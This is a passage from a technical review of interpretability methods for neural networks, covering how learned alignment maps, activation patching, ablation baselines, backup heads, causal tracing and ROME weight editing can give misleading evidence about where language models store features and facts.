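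DAS usually has such an incentive, because its standard objective keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In one small language model, a learned direction for the sentiment of a film review moved the output three times as far as replacing the review did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models, so it came largely from the training objective.

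Their comparison improves on the test of removing ignored dimensions, since copying a whole state involves no learned direction. But it can't identify every doubtful direction. In the toy network, patching along (1, 1, 0) has exactly the same effect as copying all three units, so there is no excess. The effect looks excessive only when compared with copying just h1 and h2. IIA may also hide an excess, because it records whether the answer switched and not how far the output moved.

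### A gender neuron that changes the verb

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that doesn't require an inactive unit to become active. Suppose a language model chooses the right verb form in English, and one direction in some layer determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Now suppose we add a neuron to that layer that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, with no outgoing weights. The new model behaves exactly like the old one on every text, because the neuron can't affect the output.

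Call the gender neuron g and the position along the verb direction n, with invented values for n. Let n be −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, and let the model write "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. A linear alignment map may describe the state by g and n − g instead of by g and n. To change g alone, we then have to hold n − g fixed:

| State | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
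| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | is |
| man, with g set to 1 and n held fixed | 1 | −1 | is |
| man, with g set to 1 and n − g held fixed | 1 | 1 | are |

Under this map, changing the subject's gender from masculine to feminine makes the verb plural. The network appears to follow the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs", which no competent English speaker follows. As before, the effect of changing one quantity depends on what we hold fixed.

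A rotation can produce a weaker version of the same edit. Patching along a direction halfway between g and n moves n by half the difference in g, which is 1 here, so n only reaches 0. A general linear map can also stretch the change, which makes the false rule easier to fit.

Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature using two kinds of direction, without assuming a special neuron. A direction is a *discriminative direction* for a feature if every input with the feature lies beyond some threshold on one side and every input without it lies beyond the opposite threshold. It is a *steering direction* for an output if pushing the activation past a threshold on one side always gives one behaviour and pushing it past the opposite threshold gives the other. An alignment map has found a *parasite feature* when it uses a discriminative direction to move the activation along a steering direction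 and the two directions are causally independent.

They admit that causal independence inside a network is hard to define, and they offer two conditions that they believe are generally sufficient:

- **Independence in the data:** the two directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, so a competent model should process them separately.
- **Independence in the network:** moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction switches the output.

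They prove that a linear map can join any two such directions if the inputs are well enough separated. Copying between inputs of the same gender must move the activation too little to switch the verb, while copying between inputs of different genders must move it far enough to do so. These requirements don't depend on whether the network ever uses gender to choose a verb. A similar theorem with stricter assumptions covers rotations.

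The proof also seems to require that the network give the algorithm's answers on unedited inputs, a condition the theorem doesn't list. A normal English model doesn't meet this condition, because it writes "is" after "the woman", where the false rule requires "are". As with the untrained Pythia models, the algorithm is therefore not a true abstraction of the network, although it can correctly predict the result of every edit between sentences of different genders.

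### Verb agreement and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues looked for this effect in two real models, using a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map of two coordinates. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, they trained the map on singular subjects, setting the target to a singular verb for masculine subjects and a plural verb for feminine ones. The map gave strong control over the verb on test sentences not used in training. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

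In another test, on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, researchers trained a map to control whether the model called a sentence positive or negative, based on whether the sentence was about food or entertainment. On sentences with new words, edits that switched the topic made the target label, on average, about 37 times as probable relative to the other label.

Nobody would propose these rules as explanations, so finding them does little harm. The addition task is more worrying because the researchers test a rule that an existing benchmark treats as plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. If the Llama model stores the carry as a separate variable, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The model gets over 99% of these sums right. Rotations had still failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more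 flexible map found one.

Two checks suggest that the model doesn't use the coordinates found with the map. In the first, the researchers erased both coordinates from the activation while the model did ordinary sums. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they erased two random dimensions. This small loss is strong evidence that the model can add without the coordinates, but the researchers note that other components may compensate for the erasure.

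Second, they trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. This worked for every amount, with at least 96.6% accuracy. We can describe the version for 7 as an algorithm that computes the correct sum, then shifts it by 7 if the stored carry disagrees with the digits. The carry and the digits never disagree on an unedited sum, so this algorithm gives the same answers as ordinary addition. A successful edit is therefore almost no evidence for the ordinary algorithm in particular, because the method succeeds just as well for nine others.

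The second check is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the definition of a parasite feature. Gender and verb number are clearly independent in the data, but the carry and a change of 10 aren't, since carrying a 1 is what raises the tens digit. Sutter and colleagues say that their two conditions aren't necessary, so this isn't a contradiction, but their definition alone isn't enough to decide the case that matters most in practice. They also accept that the model may store a carry in a non-linear form.

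As a further diagnostic, they propose moving activations to every point in the two-dimensional space and recording how the output changes. In the addition task, sums with and without a carry occupy separate areas, but moving a random sum into either area leaves its answer unchanged. The answer changes by 10 only when the sum is moved into other regions. Copying one coordinate from a real sum can therefore change the answer even though copying both does not, just as patching the learned direction in GPT-2 had an effect but patching the whole MLP did not. By contrast, when the researchers trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

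Sutter and colleagues treat the 2023 illusion as a special case of a parasite feature. In the illusion, the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output, and the direction that steers the output never varies in normal use. A parasite feature need not meet either condition. In the gender edit, for example, the model may use gender for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she", and it uses the verb direction all the time. The illusion also involves a single feature, name order, that the model does use somewhere, whereas the gender edit joins two unrelated features.

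### States that the network never reaches

In the toy network, every normal state has the form (x, 0, x). Patching along (1, 1, 0) produces (3, 2, 1), which no input produces, but this does not distinguish the edit from setting a single unit, since setting h3 to 5 produces (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. Of the directions along which patching changes the state, only (1, 0, 1) always leads to a normal state, and patching along it is equivalent to copying all three units.

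*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching individual coordinates will almost always create states outside the network's normal range if researchers try enough combinations. Suppose normal states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes avoids this.

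Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations, the second rebuilds an activation from a learned set of features, and the third is a version of DAS. All three moved the activations further from the normal ones than two normal samples were from each other. The researchers measured the size of the shift, not the share of edits in published research that mislead anyone, and they stress that a shift doesn't invalidate a method.

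Some shifts are harmless. A shift can't affect a claim about what the later layers output if those layers are insensitive to it, or if they respond only to a value's sign and the edit changes only its size. Grant and colleagues add that harmlessness depends on the claim, because a change that has no effect on the final output may still affect an intermediate step that interests some researchers.

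Their example of a misleading shift is a network with four hidden units that feed three more. The network outputs A if any of those three is active and B otherwise. They add the average difference between A and B states to a B state, and the output becomes A, as intended. But in one of the two B states, the output changes only because the third unit becomes active, which no normal A or B input causes. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the edit had reproduced the normal mechanism. The edit can also change how the network responds to context. In an extended version of the example, the edited network outputs a third answer, C, at a context value of 0.8, although no input leads to C at that value without the edit.

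One tested remedy adds a term to the training of DAS. For each edit, the term penalises the map for producing a state far from the average of normal activations that have the values the edited variables should now have. In a language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a modified version of this penalty alone reduced the measured shift from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also transferred better to a task with differently spaced classes.

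These results are encouraging, but they come mostly from simple tasks, and Grant and colleagues say they still lack a reliable way to recognise harmful shifts. Their own example shows that an average of normal states can be a state that the network never reaches, and can produce the wrong output. The two normal A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). None of the three later units is active in that state, so the network outputs B.

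Keeping edited states close to normal ones also wouldn't always expose a parasite feature. In the invented gender example, the edited state for "the man" has g = 1 and n = 1, which is the normal state for "the women". That state is normal among all English sentences but abnormal among the singular subjects used in the experiment, where the average state for feminine subjects has n = −1. The penalty would count against the edit only if we defined normal states using those singular subjects.

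### What makes a pathway spurious

To call a pathway spurious, researchers need some view of which variables the network really uses, which is often what they were trying to find out. Makelov and colleagues are suspicious of (1, 1, 0) in the toy network partly because copying h1 and h2 together has no effect. But copying Q and R together has no effect either, since P stays at 1. The h3 direction lies entirely within the space that Q and R describe, so anyone who took P, Q and R as the real variables could object to h3 for the same reason.

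That doesn't make every accusation arbitrary, because a view about the variables can have independent support. GPT-2's designers built the MLP as a separate component, and researchers can copy its whole activation without deciding what any direction inside it means. For gender and verb number, the support comes from ordinary behaviour. Replacing "man" with "woman" in the sentence leaves "is" as the correct verb, and a competent model still predicts it. The rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs is therefore false as a claim about the subject's gender, regardless of what happens when someone edits the activations.

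The same check doesn't settle the other two cases. Reversing the order of the names in a sentence does change which position holds the right answer, so the dispute about GPT-2 is over where the model stores that information, not whether it uses it. With addition, changing the carry requires changing the digits in the prompt. Each of the ten claims about the effect of editing the carry is true under its own map, and the model's behaviour on ordinary sums can't show which of them, if any, describes a variable the model uses.

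## Removing an attention head from GPT-2

The directions in the previous section came from a search, and researchers disagreed about what it had found. An attention head needs no search, because GPT-2's designers built it as a separate part of the network's graph. But the claim "removing this head weakens the model's preference for the right name" still depends on a choice. The rest of the network always receives something from the head, so a researcher who removes it has to decide what to send instead.

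### How GPT-2 picks the name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. The task has since become a standard test case.

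One way to find the answer is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144, that they believe does this. It has three main kinds of head:

- *Duplicate token heads* operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) operate at the last word. They pick up this signal and reduce the next group's attention to "John".
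- *Name mover heads* also operate at the last word. They attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The circuit also contains two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the loss from its mistakes in training.

The main measure is the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the score a language model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gives the right name the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

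To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over similar sentences containing three different names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference.

### What replaces the head

The simplest way to remove a head is to replace its output with zero. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's usual average output. Replacing the output with its average over other sentences removes information that varies between them, such as which name comes next, but keeps information they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Resampling instead uses the head's output on another sentence.

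The small network from the first section shows how much can depend on this choice. Its rules are a = max(0, 2·x1 − x2), b = max(0, 4·x2 − a) and y = a + 2·b. Unit a equals 3 on input (2, 1) and 2 on input (1, 0).

| Replacement for a | Output on (2, 1), normally 5 | Output on (1, 0), normally 2 |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 8 | 0 |
| average of the two values, 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| value from the other input | 6 | 3 |

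On the input (1, 0), removing a lowers the output if we replace it with zero and raises the output if we use either of the other replacements. The effect of removing a is therefore undefined until we specify the replacement.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to those of the intact model. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm predictions. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later components need. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so later components treat the sentence as a different one or receive contradictory signals. The constant is chosen to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage, so any extra damage from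 another such replacement must come from spoofing.

On the name task, for the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the average. The choice of replacement also affects which components seem most important. Li and Janson compared each replacement's ranking of the components with the ranking they got by taking values from the same sentence with other names. The correlation was 0.91 for the best constant and 0.59 for zero.

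Their method gives a definite answer to the question of how well the model could do without this component's information. The answer still depends on the chosen inputs and on how we measure damage, and it may not determine the effect on a single prompt. In the small network, if we measure damage by the average size of the change in the output, every constant from 2 to 3 is equally good, with an average change of 0.5. But the output on (2, 1) is 6 if we choose 2, and 5, its normal value, if we choose 3.

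### One circuit, many scores

The score of a whole circuit depends on even more choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two used the same procedure. It then retests the circuit for the name task with different procedures.

Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads at specified word positions with averages. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the score rose substantially. When they kept the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. This is worrying because Miller and colleagues consider this version the closest match to Wang and colleagues' claim. Replacing whole heads with resampled values instead of averages lowered the score, as did making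 replacements at every word position.

The score also depends on whether we average over sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Dividing first gives substantially higher scores for their circuit, with tens of thousands of per cent on a few single sentences.

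Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. If we use zeros, the circuit must include the components that supply the information that a name comes next. If we use averages over sentences about people, the averages already supply that information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found that circuits needed more components to perform well with zeros than with averages.

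They also demonstrate the point on a tiny transformer whose program they knew. At each position, it outputs the fraction of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input (resampling) therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero removes the position information. So the connection belongs to the correct circuit if it is tested with zeros, but not if it is tested with resampling. Earlier researchers had concluded that three search algorithms failed to recover this circuit, but the algorithms used resampling while the reference circuit assumed zeros. When the reference circuit was also based on resampling, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

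*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, preprint, October 2026) puts the different replacements on one scale, using pairs of prompts with opposite answers. A dose of +1 leaves a component at its own value, −1 gives it the value from the partner prompt, and 0 is halfway between. If we treat (2, 1) and (1, 0) as such a pair, the average is a dose of 0 and the value from the other input is a dose of −1. Setting a to zero is a dose of −5 on (2, 1), which moves a far past the partner's value, but a dose of +5 on (1, 0), which moves a away from it. That is why setting a to zero raised one output and lowered the other. The scale makes replacements easier to compare, but a researcher still has to choose the partner prompt.

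### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once to check that they had found every head that copies the name. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of them had behaved much like name movers and two had copied both names equally. One had attended more to the first "John", and one had copied the subjects of clauses.

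The 5% is a total effect, so it doesn't mean that the name movers normally contribute only 5% of the preference for "Mary". Their normal contribution is their direct effect, measured with the backup heads held at their usual values.

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response when they removed whole attention layers from a model that was recalling facts: another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. They found this puzzling, since nobody removes layers while a model is in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with losses. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes also compensate for the loss of single heads on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied between prompts,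 and sometimes it exceeded the original loss. They found that a rescaling step just before the output and small groups of neurons both contribute, and doubted that any one mechanism explains all of the compensation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the parts that compensate for a removed component were already opposing it before the removal. The terms "backup" and "self-repair" suggest instead that the network detects the damage and switches something on. Unit b in the small network fits the first description because its rule subtracts a on every run. When we set a to 0 on (2, 1), b rises from 1 to 4 under the same rule. At smaller doses, b rises linearly, whereas an emergency switch would stay off until some point and then turn on.

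Ahmad and colleagues looked for such lines in four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using a task in which the models judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. They applied different doses to these neurons and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed for or against the answer. In 68 cases the contribution changed reliably with the dose, and in 52 of those it moved in the opposite direction to the signal. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of the range. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test fitted the pattern, and the contributions of all seven moved in the opposite direction to the signal.

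This is good evidence against a switch in most of the parts they tested, but weaker evidence for their broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation, because three of the ten heads did not fit. They also selected the directions in the larger models because those directions were connected to words about truth. The straight lines hold only for doses between +1 and −1, and setting a component to zero can fall well outside that range, as it did in the small network.

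### When either cause is enough

A network can also have two active components that each suffice for the output. Suppose y is 1 if a or b is 1, and both are 1:

| Edit | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a cause is something whose removal changes the outcome, neither a nor b caused y to be 1. But removing both changes y to 0, so at least one of them must have caused it.

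Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. He argues that researchers who remove components one at a time will systematically miss such causes. For instance, two neurons may feed a third whose response levels off, so removing either input barely changes the third neuron's response.

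Backup heads are a different case, called pre-emption, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers. A backup head isn't active in the ordinary run, and researchers can find it by removing the main cause and examining the model again. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Several components often contribute to the same answer, but their contributions usually add up, so removing any one has a measurable effect.

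He recommends switching inactive components on as well as active ones off. When a and b are both 0, turning on either makes y 1, which reveals both causes. Researchers could also remove components in groups, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

Wang and colleagues also worried that a circuit might reproduce the behaviour while leaving out a second route to it. To test this, they removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two did when the heads were random subsets or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, 87% of the normal logit difference, so the circuit still lacks something that the model can use.

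### Holding the other cause fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of a particular event, which gives a better answer than simple removal. Leaving out some technical details, a = 1 is an actual cause of y = 1 if:

1. Both a and y are 1 in the actual run.
2. We can fix some of the other variables so that changing a to 0 changes y to 0.
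3. With those variables fixed and a at 1, y is still 1.
4. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) explains that Halpern calls the second condition necessity and the third sufficiency. In the example, if we hold b at 0, y is 0 when a is 0 and 1 when a is 1, so a is a cause. By the same reasoning, b is also a cause.

However, whether a alone is a cause depends on the version of the definition. The first two versions allow us to hold b at 0 although it was actually 1. Halpern's 2015 revision, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. With b held at 1, changing a makes no difference, so the cause is a and b together rather than a alone.

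The revised version works well for backup heads. Let m be a main head that is on, and let k be a backup that turns on only if m is off. The output is right if either is on. Removing m turns on k, so the output doesn't change. But k was off in the actual run, and if we hold it off, removing m makes the output wrong. So m caused the right output and k did not. Researchers also hold k at its actual value when they measure m's direct effect.

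Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about how to define actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and compares twelve formal definitions, one of them equivalent to Halpern's revision. All of these definitions are compatible with the four rows of the table above, but they differ on which combination of rows should make us say that a caused y.

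We also need a causal graph before we can apply any version, because the graph lists the variables we may hold fixed. Suppose we describe the same network by a and s, where s is 1 if a and b are equal. Then y is 0 only when a is 0 and s is 1. Both a and s are 1 in the actual run. If we change a to 0 and hold s at 1, y becomes 0, so a now passes even the simple removal test. In the original variables, this edit also changes b to 0, because b must equal a when s is 1.

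The program gives us a reason to prefer the first description if a and b are separate attention heads, but not if they are learned features within one layer. Even for heads, we have to decide whether to treat three name movers as three variables or one, and what "holding a head at 0" means. Turning off one of two heads that are normally active together may also put the network into a state that no input produces.

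### Causes that don't form a chain

Mueller's second problem is that causal dependence isn't always transitive, so A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. He uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive. But the hiker's survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it.

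The small network also contains such a case. On the input (2, 1), changing a from 3 to 5 lowers b from 1 to 0. b affects the output, because setting b to 0 while holding a at 3 lowers y from 5 to 3. Yet changing a to 5 and letting b change with it leaves y at 5, because a's direct contribution to y rises by as much as b's contribution falls.

Mueller cites conditions from Halpern that rule out such breaks. Dependence passes from A through B to C if A can produce every value of B and every path from A to C goes through B. He expects the second condition to fail for most neurons and heads, because a network has so many paths around any one of them. The complete state between two layers can serve as a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret.

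An arrow in a circuit diagram supports a claim about the two components it joins, but a claim about the ends of a longer chain needs its own test. Wang and colleagues ran such a test for the signal about the position of the repeated name. They altered this signal in the duplicate token heads and a related group, where they thought it originated. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the later S-inhibition heads did.

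The opposite mistake is to drop a component because removing it hardly changes the final output. Previous researchers had found a feature in a small Pythia model that helps it continue numbered lists, but their circuit included nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the outcome. He found earlier features that detect single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. These help explain how the model recognises a list, but the first search left them out because their effects on the final answer were too small. Keeping every such local cause, however, would soon make the circuit too large to understand.

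### Running the same prompt again

One of the name movers is head 9.6, in the tenth layer (layers are numbered from zero). Joshi and colleagues use it as an example in their 2026 position paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. As with refusal, they don't accept a successful edit as proof that head 9.6 is *the* mechanism, and the backup heads show why. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

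Their stronger warning, that counterfactual claims about a particular run are largely unverifiable, relies on Pearl's three-step method for answering such questions:

1. *Abduction*: use what happened to infer the background factors in this particular case.
2. *Action*: change the variable in question.
3. *Prediction*: work out the result while keeping the background factors as they were.

For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have output if its fifth layer had held the value it takes on "The Colosseum is in". According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary activation patching performs the second step but lacks the structural model that the other two steps require.

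This objection fails for a stated edit to a deterministic network. Abduction is easy in GPT-2 because the prompt is the only background factor and the researcher has a copy of it. The weights supply the structural model. Rerunning the prompt with the edit therefore completes all three steps and shows exactly what the model would have output. If the output is sampled at random, the researcher also has to save the random numbers. Mueller, a co-author of the position paper, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers control the whole computation.

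The objection has more force when an explanation leaves out part of the network. If someone explains the "or" network using only a and y, and both were 1, then whether y would have been 0 if a had been 0 depends on b. We can't determine whether b was on from the explanation or the two recorded values. Abduction is therefore a problem for anyone who relies on the explanation, even though one new run of the full network would give the answer.

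A rerun also shows only the effect of the edit the researcher made. "Without head 9.6, the model would have failed" leaves open what replaces the head and whether the backup heads may respond. Joshi and colleagues rightly insist that a claim of necessity must specify what is held fixed. We can run each version, but they test different claims, and none shows what would have happened if GPT-2 had never had the head. To find that out, we would have to train another model, which might learn to do the task with different heads.

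Claims about concepts raise the problem discussed in earlier sections. "If the model hadn't noticed that John occurs twice" doesn't specify an edit, and several edits might fit it. Results for one prompt also may not hold for others. If we give the fifth layer its value from the Colosseum sentence and the model answers "Rome", we have verified a counterfactual about that run, but not that the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower in the fifth layer.

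## Locating a stored fact when two interventions disagree

A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" must get the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Replacing the whole fifth layer can change the answer, but it also replaces everything else that layer holds. Researchers have therefore tried more selective experiments to find where a model stores such a fact. Some change activations during a run and others change weights, and the two methods give different locations.

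### Blurring the subject and restoring one state

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. For the Eiffel Tower, it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally, and record its internal states and the probability of "Paris".
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so "Paris" becomes less probable.
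3. Repeat the noisy run, but set one internal state, at one word position and one layer, to its value from the normal run. The effect of that state is the amount by which the probability of "Paris" rises.

Tracing measures a kind of indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues define as the change in the output from setting an intermediate variable to another value. Tracing starts from a damaged run rather than the normal run in their definition, so it can detect a component even if another component would be enough without it.

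Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last word of the subject recovered the most at layer 15, 8.7 points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is expected because the model computes its answer from them.

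At the last word of the subject, the contribution of the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the later MLPs at that position to their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so those states had been acting through the later MLPs.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that the middle MLPs receive a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any middle MLP could store any given fact equally well.

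### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues treated the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The key is a vector k that identifies the subject, and the value is the product Wk, which the layer adds to the model's running total. Their editing method, ROME, first searches for a value v* that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. If k* is the subject's key, the new matrix is

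W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying this by k* gives W′k* = v*, so the layer now produces the new value for that subject. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and keeps the change to the values for other keys small. If C is the identity matrix, for example, the value for any key at right angles to k* doesn't change.

In a test on 7,500 false facts, the edit made the new answer more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that should have kept their old answer, that answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits at the last word of the subject carried over best to reworded prompts, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with the tracing results as evidence that they understood where and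 how GPT stores facts.

### Comparing the two fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing one fact shows which layer to edit to change that fact. They compared tracing and ROME at nine of the 28 layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, for each of 652 facts that the model already completed correctly.

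The tracing score is the share of the lost probability that restoration recovers. In one example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring it to 0.462 would score one half. The editing score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

The correlation between tracing scores and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if editing worked best where tracing located a fact. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%. Many facts also had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits.

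The 0.1-point gain is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, another dataset, GPT-2 XL and other measures of success.

They also tried other kinds of edit, because erasing or strengthening a fact might depend more on its location than replacing it does. Across all combinations of edit and method, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The clearest positive relation appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task they had designed to resemble tracing, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more.

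Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped identify the last word of the subject as an important position, and ROME works better there on average. But they object to using tracing to choose a layer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, and that many layers could store a fact although only some do.

An invented network with two layers shows how two interventions can disagree about where a fact is stored. Let s be 1 if the model recognises the Eiffel Tower and 0 if noise hides it. Layer 1 adds w1·s to the output y, and layer 2 adds w2·s. An output of 1 means "Paris", −1 means "Rome", and 0 means no answer. After training, w1 is 1 and w2 is 0.

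| Experiment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hide s, then restore the layer's contribution | y returns to 1 | y stays at 0 |
| Edit the layer's weight to get "Rome" | succeeds with w1 = −1 | succeeds with w2 = −2 |
| Edit the layer's weight to get no answer | succeeds with w1 = 0 | succeeds with w2 = −1 |

Tracing singles out layer 1, but editing either layer can change the fact or even erase it. These results don't conflict, because restoring a layer's contribution shows what it currently supplies, and editing a weight can make it supply something different.

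### Optimised edits at random attention heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example in which editing at first seems to confirm the location of truthfulness, which is a broad behaviour rather than a single stored fact. Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

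Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head and selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. They then added to each head's output the average difference between its activations for the two kinds of answer. This improved the model's answers, which other models scored for truthfulness and informativeness. The same procedure was much less effective on 16 sets of 16 randomly chosen heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), often with no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

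However, the same activations had determined both which heads to choose and what to add to them. Where a probe does badly, the average difference may be mostly noise, so a poor result could come from a poor edit rather than the choice of heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. With these edits, editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training across all the heads, but editing the random sets often worked just as well.

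Sixteen heads might give an edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment one head at a time on 24 randomly chosen heads. Five of these, none of which the probes had identified, were each about as effective as training across all the heads.

A likely explanation is that training puts the needed information into the edit itself. Every head adds its output to the same residual stream, so an edit can introduce that information through many different heads. ROME also searches for the value it writes, which may help explain why it succeeds at so many layers.

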